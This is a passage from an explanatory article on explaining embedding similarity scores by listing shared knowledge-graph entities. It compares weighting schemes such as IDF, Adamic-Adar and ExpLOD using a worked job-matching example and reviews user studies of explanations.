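# Explaining embedding similarity by shared graph entities: meaningful and spurious overlap

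## What a similarity score is and what a list of shared entities adds to it

An embedding model turns each item, such as a job, a film or a protein, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training places the embeddings of items the model treats as alike close together. A search engine or a job site can then compare two items by computing a single number, called a similarity score, from their embeddings. The score is quick to compute and often useful, but it doesn't show why it is high or low. A common remedy is to look both items up in a separate collection of facts and show the user what they have in common.

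Suppose a job site's model gives a hospital data analyst and a fraud analyst a similarity score of 0.73. Under the score, the site lists three skills that both jobs require: SQL (a language for querying databases), spreadsheets and communication. These skills may not be the reason for the score, though most readers will assume they are. The list doesn't show whether the score depended on these skills or whether the skills make the two jobs alike, and a yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the other.

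### From embeddings to a score

The simplest similarity score is the dot product: multiply the two embeddings position by position and add up the results. Long embeddings can have a large dot product even when they point in rather different directions, so the usual choice is to divide the lengths out, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

Here A · B is the dot product and |A| is the length of A, which is the square root of A · A. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

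A cosine score has no fixed meaning from one model to the next, so 0.73 does not mean "73% alike". In *Updates to Related Occupations for the O*NET Program*, Harris and Dahlke (2025) compare occupations from O*NET, the U.S. Department of Labor's occupation database, on what people do in them, what the jobs are called and what workers need to know. The average scores on these three measures are 0.302, 0.182 and 0.924. A score of 0.73 would be about three standard deviations above the average for job titles and more than five below the average for knowledge ratings. Harris and Dahlke put all three measures on a common scale before averaging them, and staff then check the resulting lists by hand. In the 2025 update, staff replaced 190 of the 6,350 related occupations they reviewed.

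Some models are much worse than this. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports that two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996 in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A single coordinate holds 41% of the variance and outweighs the rest, so nearly every pair looks alike. Most models tuned for similarity don't have this problem, and on those that don't, Parupudi found no simple alternative that beat cosine by a usable margin.

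Cosine scores can be arbitrary when a model learned its embeddings from dot products. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear recommender models, which predict what a user will like from the dot product of a user embedding and an item embedding. Under one common training objective, stretching some dimensions of the user embeddings and shrinking the same dimensions of the item embeddings changes the cosines between items without changing any prediction. Steck and colleagues show that one permissible rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. For such a model, an explanation of why a pair scored 0.73 would be hard to take seriously, because an equally good version of the model gives the pair a different score.

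### The graph and the entities in it

The facts behind the list usually come from a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are things and whose edges are stated relations between them. Bianchi, Rossiello and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Explainable AI*, write each fact as a triple of head, relation and tail, such as (New York City, country, United States). A job graph holds triples such as (fraud analyst, requires, SQL). If another triple links the hospital data analyst to SQL, SQL is a shared entity of the two jobs, meaning a node with an edge to both. A shared-entity list names these nodes for one pair of items, usually in descending order of weight.

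Current hiring software uses the same construction. In *JobMatchAI* (2026), one kind of edge connects candidates to the skills they have, and another connects jobs to the skills they require. *JobMatchAI* calls a skill connected to both a candidate and a job a verified skill match. Many of the skill names come from ESCO, the European Commission's classification of nearly 14,000 skills and over 3,000 occupations.

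The list of ESCO skills that two occupations share can be long. *Megatrend and Intervention Impact Analyser for Jobs* (2017), an entry in a European data hackathon, counts 35 essential skills for bus drivers, 22 of which private chauffeurs share. It uses the ratio, 22/35 or about 0.63, as a similarity measure, without any embedding.

"Verified" is a strong word for these edges, because a person or program had to decide that a job requires a skill. In *Efficient Text Encoders for Labor Market Analysis* (Decorte, Van Hautte and colleagues, 2025), twelve AI experts tagged job advertisements with ESCO skills, and their average agreement was 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Decorte and colleagues consider that high for so many possible labels, and it probably is. Still, two careful people can draw noticeably different graphs from the same advertisements, and so get different lists of shared skills.

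### A worked example

The two analysts can serve as a test case if the model that scores them is simple enough to understand. The hospital data analyst (A) and the fraud analyst (B) are in an invented catalogue of 1,000 jobs. Of these, 800 require communication, 500 require spreadsheets and 100 require SQL.

The toy model gives every skill its own vector, perpendicular to all the others, and embeds a job by adding up the vectors of its skills. The squared lengths of the skill vectors are 4 for communication, 3 for spreadsheets and 1 for SQL. The skills that only job A has add 4 to its squared length, and those that only job B has add 2 to its squared length.

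Because the vectors are perpendicular, a skill contributes to the dot product only when both jobs have it, and it then contributes its squared length. The arithmetic is short:

- A · B = 4 + 3 + 1 = 8
- |A|² = 8 + 4 = 12
- |B|² = 8 + 2 = 10
- cos(A, B) = 8 / √(12 × 10) = 8/√120 ≈ 0.73

Communication supplies half of the dot product and SQL one eighth. Many sites list the rarest skill first, which would put the three shared skills in the reverse order of their contributions. The skills that the jobs don't share lower the cosine, which would otherwise be 1, but a list of shared skills can't show them.

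The dimensions of real embeddings do not correspond to skills, and we can't expect real embeddings to be sums of perpendicular parts. The toy model is useful because we know exactly how it depends on each skill, so we can check an explanation against that.

### Three kinds of model, and whether the graph ever reached them

In the toy model, the score is computed from the same skills that appear in the graph. Whether this is true of a real system depends on the kind of model it uses.

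A text encoder works from words. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of neural layers and often averages the result into one embedding (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*). The graph behind the explanation normally plays no part in training or scoring. For example, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching*, trained LinkedIn's encoder on the raw text of job posts and member profiles to predict which members had applied for which jobs. Any wording associated with applying can raise the score. Opitz and colleagues ask whether a high score from such models reflects meaning or merely overlapping tokens. The same question applies to A and B, since both job titles contain the word "analyst".

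Some text encoders fall in between. Decorte and colleagues trained one, JobBERT V2, on about 5.6 million job advertisements to match each job title with the ESCO skills that another model had extracted from the advertisement. One training example pairs a consultant's title with a list that includes "Oracle Data Integrator" and "think analytically". These embeddings were therefore shaped by the names of ESCO's skills, but not by ESCO's own links between occupations and skills, which would normally be used to build a list of shared entities.

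Node embeddings learned from random walks start from a graph and need no text. DeepWalk and node2vec are the best-known methods. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Representation Learning on Graphs*, explain the procedure: a program takes many short random walks from every node, then adjusts the embeddings until the dot product or the angle between two of them roughly tracks how likely a walk from one node is to visit the other. If the walks ran over the graph that also supplies the explanation, shared skills did help to form the score. They did so in their own proportions, however. A walk that leaves A through SQL has a 1 in 100 chance of stepping to B next, because 100 jobs require SQL. Through communication the chance is 1 in 800. On these two-step routes SQL counts eight times as much as communication, whereas in the toy model communication counts four times as much as SQL. A list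 with SQL at the top would fit the one model fairly well and misstate the other. (Only fairly well, because the embeddings reproduce the walks approximately and longer walks mix in other routes.)

After training, these embeddings are just entries in a lookup table. The graph influenced their values, but the program does not use the graph again to score a pair.

A graph neural network uses the graph for scoring. Each layer combines a node's own features with those of its neighbours, so an edge from A to SQL is an input to A's embedding, just as a word is an input to a text encoder. In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs*, Daza, Chu and colleagues (2024) point out that because the network computes the embedding from neighbours and features by an explicit function, a researcher can ask which of those inputs a given score depended on.

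Even then, shared skills may explain only a small part of the similarity score. LinkedIn's full system feeds its text embeddings into a graph neural network, partly because Liu and colleagues judge that text embeddings don't capture relational information effectively. The training graph has 763 million nodes and 12.3 billion edges. Skill nodes connect members and jobs, but so do records of who applied where, so two jobs could come out similar because the same people applied to both. The network also samples a limited number of neighbours for each node (up to 100 in the published experiments), so some edges in the graph may not enter the calculation. A list of shared skills would not show whether shared applicants affected the score or which edges the network sampled.

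### True of the world, true of the model

A list of shared skills can thus describe two jobs accurately but misrepresent how the model compared them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Most later work on explanation uses this distinction. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the stated reasons are the model's own. They also hold that faithfulness is a matter of degree and that human judges should have no part in measuring it, because anyone who could recognize a faithful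 explanation by looking at it would already understand the model.

Six years later, the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can still test faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

A justification is a reason for accepting a match, and it need not describe how the model arrived at the match. A recruiter who learns that hospital analysts and fraud analysts both need SQL has a reason to consider a hospital analyst for a fraud team. That reason is just as good if the model scored the pair on the word "analyst", although the list of shared entities then doesn't explain the score. A list can also explain the score correctly but be wrong about the jobs. Suppose someone has linked the fraud analyst to "patient records" by mistake, and a graph neural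 network gives the pair a higher score because of that edge. A list that is faithful to the model has to include "patient records", even though fraud analysts never use them.

A skill can also be required by both jobs and contribute to the score, yet give no reason to think the jobs alike. Communication does this in the toy model. Of all possible pairs of jobs in the catalogue, 64% share communication and about 1% share SQL, so sharing communication gives someone planning a career move almost no information about A and B in particular. Overlap is meaningful when it gives a reason, for the purpose at hand, to treat two items alike. It is spurious when it comes from chance, errors in the data or features common to most pairs. For a training company that wants to put both analysts in one course on presenting results, communication may be the most useful entry on the list. Lists can also contain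 duplicates. Decorte and colleagues found that ESCO lists "machine learning" and "utilise machine learning" as separate skills, so a pair that shares both has only one skill in common.

Researchers and designers hold three views of what a shared-entity list should do. The first is that the list should give a person a good reason to accept or reject the match, however the model arrived at it. This view has roots in work such as *Tagsplanations* (Vig, Sen and Riedl, 2009), which explained recommendations using tags that users had attached to items. The second, held by Daza and colleagues, is that an explanation of a score must come from the model's own calculation and exclude graph facts that didn't affect the score. The third is that designers should build shared entities into the score itself, as the hackathon entry did with its 22 skills out of 35, so that the score is calculated from the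 list.

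## How shared entities are found and ranked

To list shared entities, a program usually finds the graph node for each of the two items, collects the nodes linked to each, and keeps the nodes in both collections. It then gives each of these a weight, sorts them by weight and shows the top few. For the hospital data analyst and the fraud analyst, the shared nodes are communication, spreadsheets and SQL, so only the weights are left to choose. In real graphs, the earlier steps also affect which entities rank highest.

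### Finding the nodes

ExpLOD, a program that explains film, book and music recommendations, finds nodes by title. *Linked Open Data-based Explanations for Transparent Recommender Systems* (Musto, Narducci and colleagues, 2018) describes how it searches DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia, and takes the first result without checking which of several works with that title it has found. If no title matches exactly, it takes the one with the closest spelling. The paper's example matches the book *The Shining* to DBpedia's address for the film. This may be a writing error, since the paper later calls *The Shining* a movie, but a program that made the same mistake would list the film's cast among the novel's properties.

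Skills are harder to match than titles, because employers write the same skill in many ways. Dawoud, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Based Analysis of AI-Driven Labor Market Transitions*, built a graph from 9,978 Egyptian job postings. A language model extracted the skills, and a second program merged any two names whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.88, so that "Excel" and "MS Excel" became one node. This left 19,766 distinct skills, compared with 12,847 at a threshold of 0.82 and 31,456 at 0.94.

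The threshold affects the ranking because most weights depend on how many jobs are linked to a skill node. Suppose the toy catalogue split its 100 SQL jobs evenly between "SQL" and "SQL queries". Two jobs with the same label would seem to share a skill that only 50 jobs require, so that skill would rank higher, while two jobs with different labels would seem not to share it.

A designer also has to decide how far from each item the program should search. ExpLOD's basic version collects only properties linked directly to an item. The extended version goes one link further, so it can connect two films whose different directors both won an Edgar Award. For 8,121 films, DBpedia supplied 36,585 direct properties and 34,724 broader ones. *Post-hoc recommendation explanations through an efficient exploitation of the DBpedia category hierarchy* (Du, Ranwez and colleagues, 2022) uses the whole category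 hierarchy, including to keep redundant properties out of the explanation.

### Counting without weights

The simplest approach is to count shared entities, treating them all alike. This can rank pairs, but not the entities within a pair. *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?* (Hilman and Koltai, 2026) uses such counts to connect occupations that require the same AI-related skills, based on job advertisements from ten countries. Most major occupation groups were connected when every link of two or more shared skills was kept, but only three remained when 802 shared skills were required: computing and mathematics, business and finance, and architecture and engineering.

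Occupations with long skill lists have an advantage in such a count. Hilman and Koltai therefore also calculate Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared skills by the number of skills that at least one of the two occupations requires:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the two jobs share three skills, and the hospital data analyst needs two others and the fraud analyst one other, there are six distinct skills in total and J is 3/6, or 0.5.

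Jaccard similarity is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show how much of someone's present job would carry over to a new one. Dawoud and colleagues instead require the two jobs to share at least three skills, and the shared skills to make up at least half of the old job's skills. (The hackathon entry's ratio for bus drivers and chauffeurs was one-sided in the same way.) The move from data entry clerk to administrative manager passes this test. Its Jaccard similarity is only 12% because the manager's job requires 35 skills that the clerk's doesn't.

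None of these measures distinguishes a skill that most jobs require from one that few do. Hilman and Koltai found that the occupations they studied formed two groups, with hardly more links inside the groups than chance would produce. They interpret this as a sign that AI-related occupations draw on a common pool of skills, but point out that a few skills required in many occupations could produce the same pattern. Python and SQL are obvious candidates.

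### Discounts for common entities

The standard remedy is inverse document frequency, or IDF. If n of the N items in a catalogue are linked to an entity, its weight is

IDF = log(N / n)

Musto and colleagues added IDF to ExpLOD because very common properties such as "American Films" would otherwise keep appearing in explanations. IDF gives a weight of zero to an entity that every item has.

Two other discounts come from link prediction, the task of guessing which edges are missing from a network:

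- Adamic–Adar weight = 1 / log n
- Resource allocation weight = 1 / n

*The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) explains both by the limited "bandwidth" of a node. Someone with hundreds of collaborators doesn't have time to introduce them all to one another, so two people are more likely to meet through a shared acquaintance who knows few others. In *Predicting Missing Links via Local Information* (2009), Zhou, Lü and Zhang derived the resource allocation weight by supposing that each shared neighbour has one unit of a resource and divides it equally among all its neighbours, so each receives 1/n. This matches the step probabilities of the random walks described earlier.

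1/log n and 1/n behave similarly when n is small, but they differ greatly for the skills in the toy catalogue. Communication has eight times as many jobs as SQL, so its resource allocation weight is one eighth of SQL's, but its Adamic–Adar weight is only about 31% lower. A skill required by all 1,000 jobs would have an IDF of zero but would still have two thirds of SQL's Adamic–Adar weight.

The evidence that such discounts help is weaker than their popularity suggests. Zhou and colleagues hid a tenth of the links in each of six networks and measured how often a hidden link scored higher than a pair with no link. In a network of US airports, the plain count of shared neighbours scored 0.937, Adamic–Adar 0.925 and resource allocation 0.955. In a network of proteins, the three were almost equal, at 0.889, 0.888 and 0.890. Adamic–Adar did not beat the plain count on any of the six. Link prediction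 differs from explaining a match, but it is the kind of task for which researchers devised these two weights.

### Information content in an ontology

An ontology arranges entities from general to specific, and there a count of direct links can make a general class look rare. Few things may be linked directly to "medium of exchange", although every coin and credit card is one. Resnik (1995), in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, solves this by counting upwards, so that each occurrence of "dime" also counts as an occurrence of "coin", "cash" and so on. If p(c) is the probability that a random instance falls under class c, then

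information content of c = −log p(c)

The most general class has a probability of 1, so its information content is zero. If we estimate p(c) as n/N, where n includes everything below c, the formula is IDF with the hierarchy taken into account. Resnik estimated p(c) from the nouns in a million words of English text.

Resnik scores two concepts by the one shared class with the highest information content, a restriction that later measures relax. A nickel and a dime are both coins, but the most specific class that a nickel shares with a credit card is "medium of exchange". On 28 pairs of nouns, the scores had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings. When Resnik replaced the logarithm with 1 − p(c), the correlation fell to 0.67. Both versions choose the same shared class for any pair, because both rise as p(c) falls, so the drop came only from the change in the sizes of the scores.

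The same experiment shows how a discount for common classes can make a mapping error worse. Tobacco scored 7.63 with alcohol, because both are drugs, and 8.26 with horse. "Horse" is slang for heroin, so the program had classed tobacco and horse as narcotics. Because "narcotic" is more specific than "drug", the match based on the wrong meaning scored higher.

### Weights that depend on the job or the relation

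All the weights so far give SQL the same value in every job. Revealed comparative advantage, or RCA, takes into account how much a particular job depends on a skill. Giabelli, Malandri and colleagues (2021), in *Skills2Graph*, calculate it from more than 2.5 million job advertisements. They start from the skill frequency f(o, s), the fraction of advertisements for occupation o that mention skill s, and compute

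RCA(o, s) = [f(o, s) / Σ f(o, all skills)] / [Σ f(all occupations, s) / Σ f(all occupations, all skills)]

The numerator is the skill's share of all skill mentions for the occupation, and the denominator is its share across all occupations. If SQL makes up 6% of the skill mentions for fraud analysts and 1% of those in the whole market, its RCA for fraud analysts is 6. A skill as common among fraud analysts as in the whole market has an RCA of 1, however often employers ask for it. Giabelli and colleagues rescale the values so that each occupation's highest is 1, and treat a skill as required if its rescaled value is at least 0.6.

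When a graph records only whether a job requires a skill, every frequency is 0 or 1. The RCA of a skill for a given job is then a constant divided by n, so it ranks skills the same way as resource allocation. A pair of jobs has two RCA values for each shared skill, which a designer has to combine. *Skill-Driven Certification Pathways* (Kovalev, Stefanac and Rizoiu, 2025) multiplies them, which in a yes-or-no graph amounts to a discount of 1/n². It also multiplies by the similarity between skills and adds up the results over all pairs of skills, including pairs of different skills. Experience with one database program can then count towards a job that requires another, but a list of the skills both jobs require wouldn't show this.

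Graphs such as DBpedia have many kinds of relation, some much more informative than others. For example, one path from the film *Batman* (1989) leads through its director, Tim Burton, to "Gothic Films", and another leads through him to "1958 births". *Not all Embeddings are created Equal* (Saeed, Chelmis and Prasanna, 2018) proposes a weight called specificity to identify the more informative relations. The specificity of an entity to a film is the number of paths of a given length from the film to the entity, divided by the number of all paths of that length that reach the entity. For a direct link this is again 1/n, where n is the number of items linked to the entity, provided that each item has only one edge to it.

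Computing this for every pair of nodes in a large graph is impractical, as Saeed, Chelmis and Prasanna explain in *Extracting Entity-specific Substructures for RDF Graph Embeddings*. They instead score a relation, such as "director, then known for", for a whole type of item, such as films. A program starts at a random film, follows the relation to some entity, walks back along any path of the same length and checks whether it has landed on a film. The fraction of walks that do is the relation's specificity to films. Saeed and colleagues developed this measure to guide the random walks from which embeddings are learned, but it could also help a designer decide whether a site should list shared skills, employers or cities. It can't rank the analysts' three skills, which all get the same weight because the same relation, "requires", leads to them.

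### ExpLOD and PEM

ExpLOD combines IDF with a measure of how well a property fits a user who has liked several items. Let L be the set of liked items and R the set of recommended items, and let n(p, L) and n(p, R) be the numbers of items in each that have property p. The score is

ExpLOD(p) = [α × n(p, L) / |L| + β × n(p, R) / |R|] × IDF(p)

Musto and colleagues set α and β to 0.5 and use the top three properties. If we compare just two items, one liked and one recommended, both fractions are 1 for any property they share, so the bracket becomes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and ExpLOD's score reduces to IDF.

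The Property-based Explanation Model, or PEM, has a different formula. As Zanon, da Rocha and Manzato (2025) give it in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Explanation Metrics in Recommender Systems with LLMs*, it is

PEM(p) = {[n(p, L) / |L|] / [n / N]} × log n

The ratio compares how common a property is among the liked items with how common it is in the catalogue, much as RCA compares one occupation with all occupations. The logarithm is meant to limit the scores of very rare properties. For a single pair, n(p, L) / |L| is 1, so the formula reduces to (N/n) × log n.

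This still favours rarer properties, except among the very rarest. Since N is the same for every property, the order depends on (log n)/n, which is 0.347 for n = 2, 0.366 for n = 3 and 0.347 for n = 4, and keeps falling as n grows. A property that only the two items have therefore ranks below one that three items have and ties with one that four have, which is a very mild penalty for rarity in a catalogue of thousands.

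The two formulas differ more when the user has liked several items. Suppose a recommended film shares a property with one of four liked films. ExpLOD gives the property 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 = 0.625 of the weight it would have if all four liked films had it. PEM gives it 0.25 of that weight, so PEM favors properties found in all the liked films more strongly than ExpLOD does.

ExpLOD's extended version tends to rank broader properties above the direct properties beneath them, because it scores a broader property by adding up the scores of those direct properties and multiplying the total by the broader property's own IDF. Suppose two films share a director who has won an Edgar Award. The score of "Edgar Award winner" is then at least the director's score times the award's IDF. With natural logarithms, that IDF is above 1 whenever fewer than about 37% of items fall under the broader property (10%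 with base-10 logarithms), so the award nearly always outranks the director. The sample explanations from Musto and colleagues fit this pattern. The basic version recommends *Memento* because Christopher Nolan also directed *The Prestige*, while the extended version mentions an Edgar Award winner instead of naming the director, though most film fans would probably find Nolan's name more useful.

### Centrality as a discount and as a reward

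Some designers rank entities by centrality, which measures how well connected a node is. The simplest centrality is degree, the number of edges a node has, which the discounts for common entities already use. PageRank, which seems to offer more than degree, scores each node by how often a random walker visits it. The walker moves along random edges and occasionally restarts at a random node.

On an undirected graph, PageRank adds little to degree. Suppose a walker on a connected graph with M edges never restarts, and its chance of being at a node with k edges is k/2M. It leaves by each of those edges with equal probability, so it crosses any edge in a given direction with probability 1/2M. The chance that it arrives at a node with k edges is therefore k/2M, the same as before the step. No other set of probabilities stays constant, so over a long walk the number of visits to each node is proportional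 to its degree. In the toy catalogue, the walker visits communication eight times as often as SQL. Dividing by the number of visits would reproduce the resource allocation weights. Restarts change the proportions somewhat, and in a directed graph PageRank can differ from degree much more, because it then depends on which nodes point to an entity.

DBpedia's links are directed, and PageRank is also high for broad categories there. Saeed and colleagues quote values of 0.59 for "Gothic Films", 57 for Burbank, California, where *Batman* director Tim Burton was born, and 161 for "1958 births". A program that preferred high PageRank would describe the film by its director's birth year.

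Other researchers do prefer well-connected entities, and with good reason. Dawoud and colleagues look for "bridge skills" that could help workers to move from one part of the labour market to another. They define these by betweenness, which adds up, over all pairs of other nodes, the fraction of the shortest paths between them that pass through a given node:

betweenness of v = Σ σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t)

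Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ(s, t | v) is the number of those that pass through v. The ranking, however, uses a simpler measure called connection pairs, which is meant to count pairs of jobs that share a skill but belong to different communities of jobs. The top skill, project planning and scheduling, is required by 577 jobs and has 332,352 connection pairs, which equals 577 × 576. The other nine values in the ranking also equal n(n − 1), where n is the number of jobs that require the skill. The published figures therefore seem to include pairs of jobs from the same community, and they rank the skills from most to least common, the reverse of the order IDF would give.

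The same study calculates what it calls a PageRank-style importance score by multiplying the number of jobs that require a skill by the number of occupation categories the skill appears in. The calculation doesn't use a random walk, and common skills again rank highest. A list "ranked by centrality" can therefore put the most generic entities first or last, so a reader has to check the formula.

There is also an argument for showing users common entities. Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Recommendation Reasoning through Knowledge Graphs for Explanation Path Quality*, suggest that people may understand an explanation better if they already know the entity in it, though an obscure one might teach them something new. Zanon and colleagues use a measure from this line of work that scores explanations higher when their entities are popular. A program that ranks by IDF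 is designed to favor rare entities, so it scores lower on that measure.

### The analysts' three skills under each weight

The table below shows each skill's percentage of the total weight when a program compares the hospital data analyst with the fraud analyst. The RCA row uses the yes-or-no graph and multiplies the two jobs' values. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Weight | Communication (800 jobs) | Spreadsheets (500 jobs) | SQL (100 jobs) |
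|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| IDF, and ExpLOD for one pair | 7 | 22 | 72 |
| Adamic–Adar | 28 | 30 | 41 |
| Resource allocation | 9 | 15 | 75 |
| PEM for one pair | 13 | 19 | 69 |
| RCA, both jobs multiplied | 1 | 4 | 95 |
| Connection pairs, n(n − 1) | 71 | 28 | 1 |
| Actual share of the dot product | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 |

IDF, Adamic–Adar, resource allocation, PEM and RCA all rank SQL first and communication last. The first three depend only on n and fall as n rises, so they rank shared entities in the same order as each other for any pair of items in any graph. If a site shows only the names of the top three skills, a designer can use any of these three measures without changing the page.

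The sizes of the weights matter when a site displays them or uses them to decide how many skills to list. If the site showed the weights as bars beside the skills, SQL would look like the main reason the two jobs are alike under IDF, while three skills would look fairly similar in importance under Adamic–Adar. If the site listed skills until they covered 70% of the total weight, it would list only SQL under IDF or resource allocation, and both SQL and spreadsheets under Adamic–Adar.

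Connection pairs is the only weight in the table that ranks the skills in the same order as their actual shares of the dot product. This is a coincidence, because the toy model's skill vectors don't depend on how many jobs require each skill. Every row except the last comes from the graph alone, so those lists would be the same even if the model had given the two jobs a score of 0.10.

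## The view that the list should justify the match to a person

People who want the list to justify the match see it as an advantage that the model's score has no effect on the list. A recruiter needs reasons she can check. She can find out whether hospital analysts and fraud analysts both use SQL, but she can't inspect an embedding. Even a perfect account of how the model arrived at 0.73 wouldn't tell her whether the model was right. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports a version of this point, the objection that even an after-the-fact explanation that reproduced the model's reasoning wouldn't justify accepting the output. The objection seems at least as much of a problem for the view that an explanation only has to be faithful.

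Often there is also no better reason to give. The model may belong to another company, or it may use nothing that a reader would recognise as a reason. Collaborative filtering, a standard method, recommends films that people with similar ratings liked, without using any facts about the films. A faithful explanation would be that people with similar ratings liked this film. Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2022), in *Post Processing Recommender Systems with Knowledge Graphs for Recency, Popularity, and Diversity*, suggest that users may find this too generic to trust. Viewers can at least have an opinion about a shared director.

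*J-Recs* (2020) points out that an explanation made separately from the recommendation works with any recommender, and that designers can vary it without changing the algorithm. Zhang and Chen, in *Explainable Recommendation* (2018), hold that such explanations should still be true information, even though they are decoupled from the model. The approach is still current, and *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes methods that justify any recommender's output without access to its parameters or training.

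### From liked films to a sentence

ExpLOD, whose ranking formula appeared earlier, is the best-studied example. Its inputs are the items a user has liked and the items a recommender has suggested, without the recommender's scores. It puts the top-ranked properties into a template, which in the earlier *Memento* example produces "since you sometimes like movies whose director is Christopher Nolan". It chooses "sometimes", "often" or "always" according to how frequently the property occurs, and if two liked films lead to the same property, it joins them with "and". It can also merge the explanations of several recommendations that share a property.

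Musto and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that the framework's independence from the algorithm doesn't mean it can explain how the algorithm works or generated the recommendations. It only shows users "why they might like the recommended items".

### What users made of the explanations

In *ExpLOD*, Musto, Narducci and colleagues (2016) describe the program's first user study, which tested with 308 participants whether its explanations made recommendations more transparent, trustworthy and engaging. They report that these explanations did better than both a non-personalised explanation and one based on popularity.

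The second study, with 680 people, covered films, books and music. Musto and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three recommenders: a random-walk method (personalised PageRank), a content-based system that compared descriptions from Wikipedia, or collaborative filtering. They also assigned each participant to the basic version of ExpLOD, which uses only direct properties, or the extended version, which adds broader ones.

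Participants rated at least three items in each domain and received a recommendation with an explanation. They then scored statements from 1 to 5, including "I understood why this movie was recommended to me", which measured transparency. To measure effectiveness, Musto and colleagues asked people to rate the recommended item, showed them a trailer, an excerpt or some songs, and asked them to rate it again. A small gap between the two ratings suggests that the explanation helped people judge the item in advance. The table gives averages over the three recommenders.

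| | Transparency, direct | Transparency, broader | Trust, direct | Trust, broader | Rating gap, direct | Rating gap, broader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 3.66 | 3.70 | 3.39 | 3.55 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Books | 3.54 | 3.60 | 3.25 | 3.41 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Music | 3.42 | 3.60 | 3.25 | 3.46 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Broader properties raised trust significantly in all three domains. For films and music, the average rating gap also grew slightly, meaning that people judged the suggestions a little less accurately, but these increases were not statistically significant. For books, the gap shrank. A justification is supposed to help people decide, and higher trust doesn't show that it has. The study also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell from it how much either kind helped.

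ExpLOD did worse in a later experiment. In *Generating Post-Hoc Review-based Natural Language Justifications for Recommender Systems*, Musto, de Gemmis and colleagues showed 286 people ExpLOD's explanation beside one assembled from favourable passages in reviews of the recommended item. More people preferred the review-based version on all five measures, for both films and books. For films, 47% preferred it on transparency and 39% preferred ExpLOD's. On whether the explanation helped them discover something new, the split was 67% to 25%.

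The comparison slightly favored the review method, because the researchers used whichever version of it had done best on each measure in an earlier test. The result still matters for this view, because the review-based text doesn't mention anything the user has liked before. If the aim is to give people good reasons, a list of shared entities has to be judged against reasons that don't involve sharing. Musto and colleagues attribute the large difference in discovery to ExpLOD's reliance on well-known facts, such as a film's director or actors.

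### Measures that reward well-known entities

Balloccu and colleagues propose three measures of explanation quality. Linking Interaction Recency is high when an explanation refers to something the user watched or heard recently. Explanation Type Diversity is high when a set of explanations uses many kinds of relation, such as "directed" and "starred". Shared Entity Popularity (SEP) is based on the idea that familiar entities help readers, and is high when the shared entities have many links in the graph.

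To compute SEP, a program sorts all entities of one type, such as actors, from the fewest links to the most. If v(i) is the number of links of the i-th entity, then

SEP(i) = (1 − β) × SEP(i − 1) + β × v(i), with SEP(1) = v(1)

The program then rescales each type's values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and averages them over a user's explanations. Suppose communication, spreadsheets and SQL were the only skills in the toy catalogue, and β were 0.3. SQL would start at 100, spreadsheets would get 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 500 = 220, and communication would get 0.7 × 220 + 0.3 × 800 = 394. After rescaling, SQL would have a SEP of 0, spreadsheets 0.41 and communication 1.

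This is the reverse of the order under IDF, and the same happens whenever the entities are of one type and their links are to items. (The formula also has a quirk: two skills required by equally many jobs can get different scores, depending on which one the program happens to sort first.)

The evidence that people want popular entities is thin. Balloccu and colleagues sent 104 people a questionnaire that showed two explanations of the same recommendation, one with a popular shared entity and one with an unpopular one. The popular entity appealed to 40%, the unpopular one to 24.3%, and 35.7% said it didn't matter. These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 104, but they match 28, 17 and 25 out of 70, so perhaps only 70 people answered. If so, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 17 would occur about one time in seven even if people had no overall preference. The other two measures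 have firmer support, since 64.6% preferred an explanation that mentioned a recent item and only 6.8% one that mentioned an older item, while 70% preferred a list with more varied explanations.

Balloccu and colleagues say that a platform might maximise popularity to promote familiarity or minimise it to promote novelty. In follow-up work, they warn that maximising SEP could fill a user's explanations with the same few famous names, and they add a measure of how many different shared entities appear.

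Balloccu and colleagues apply the measures to PGPR, a recommender that finds products by moving through a knowledge graph, so it has its own path for each recommendation. PGPR normally explains a product with the path it was most likely to take. They argue that users might find another path more helpful, and let a program pick one. Few researchers set aside a model's own reasons when, as here, they are available. The usual argument for justification is that those reasons are hard to obtain.

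### Language models that choose the explanation

Zanon and colleagues tested whether language models could do well on all three measures at once. They took 610 users of the film site MovieLens and 1,875 users of the music site LastFM, and built knowledge graphs of the films and artists from Wikidata, a public database. Six recommenders each produced five recommendations per user: one that recommends the most popular items, personalised PageRank, a neighbour-based method (UserKNN), and three methods that learn from users' past choices (BPR-MF, EASE and NCF).

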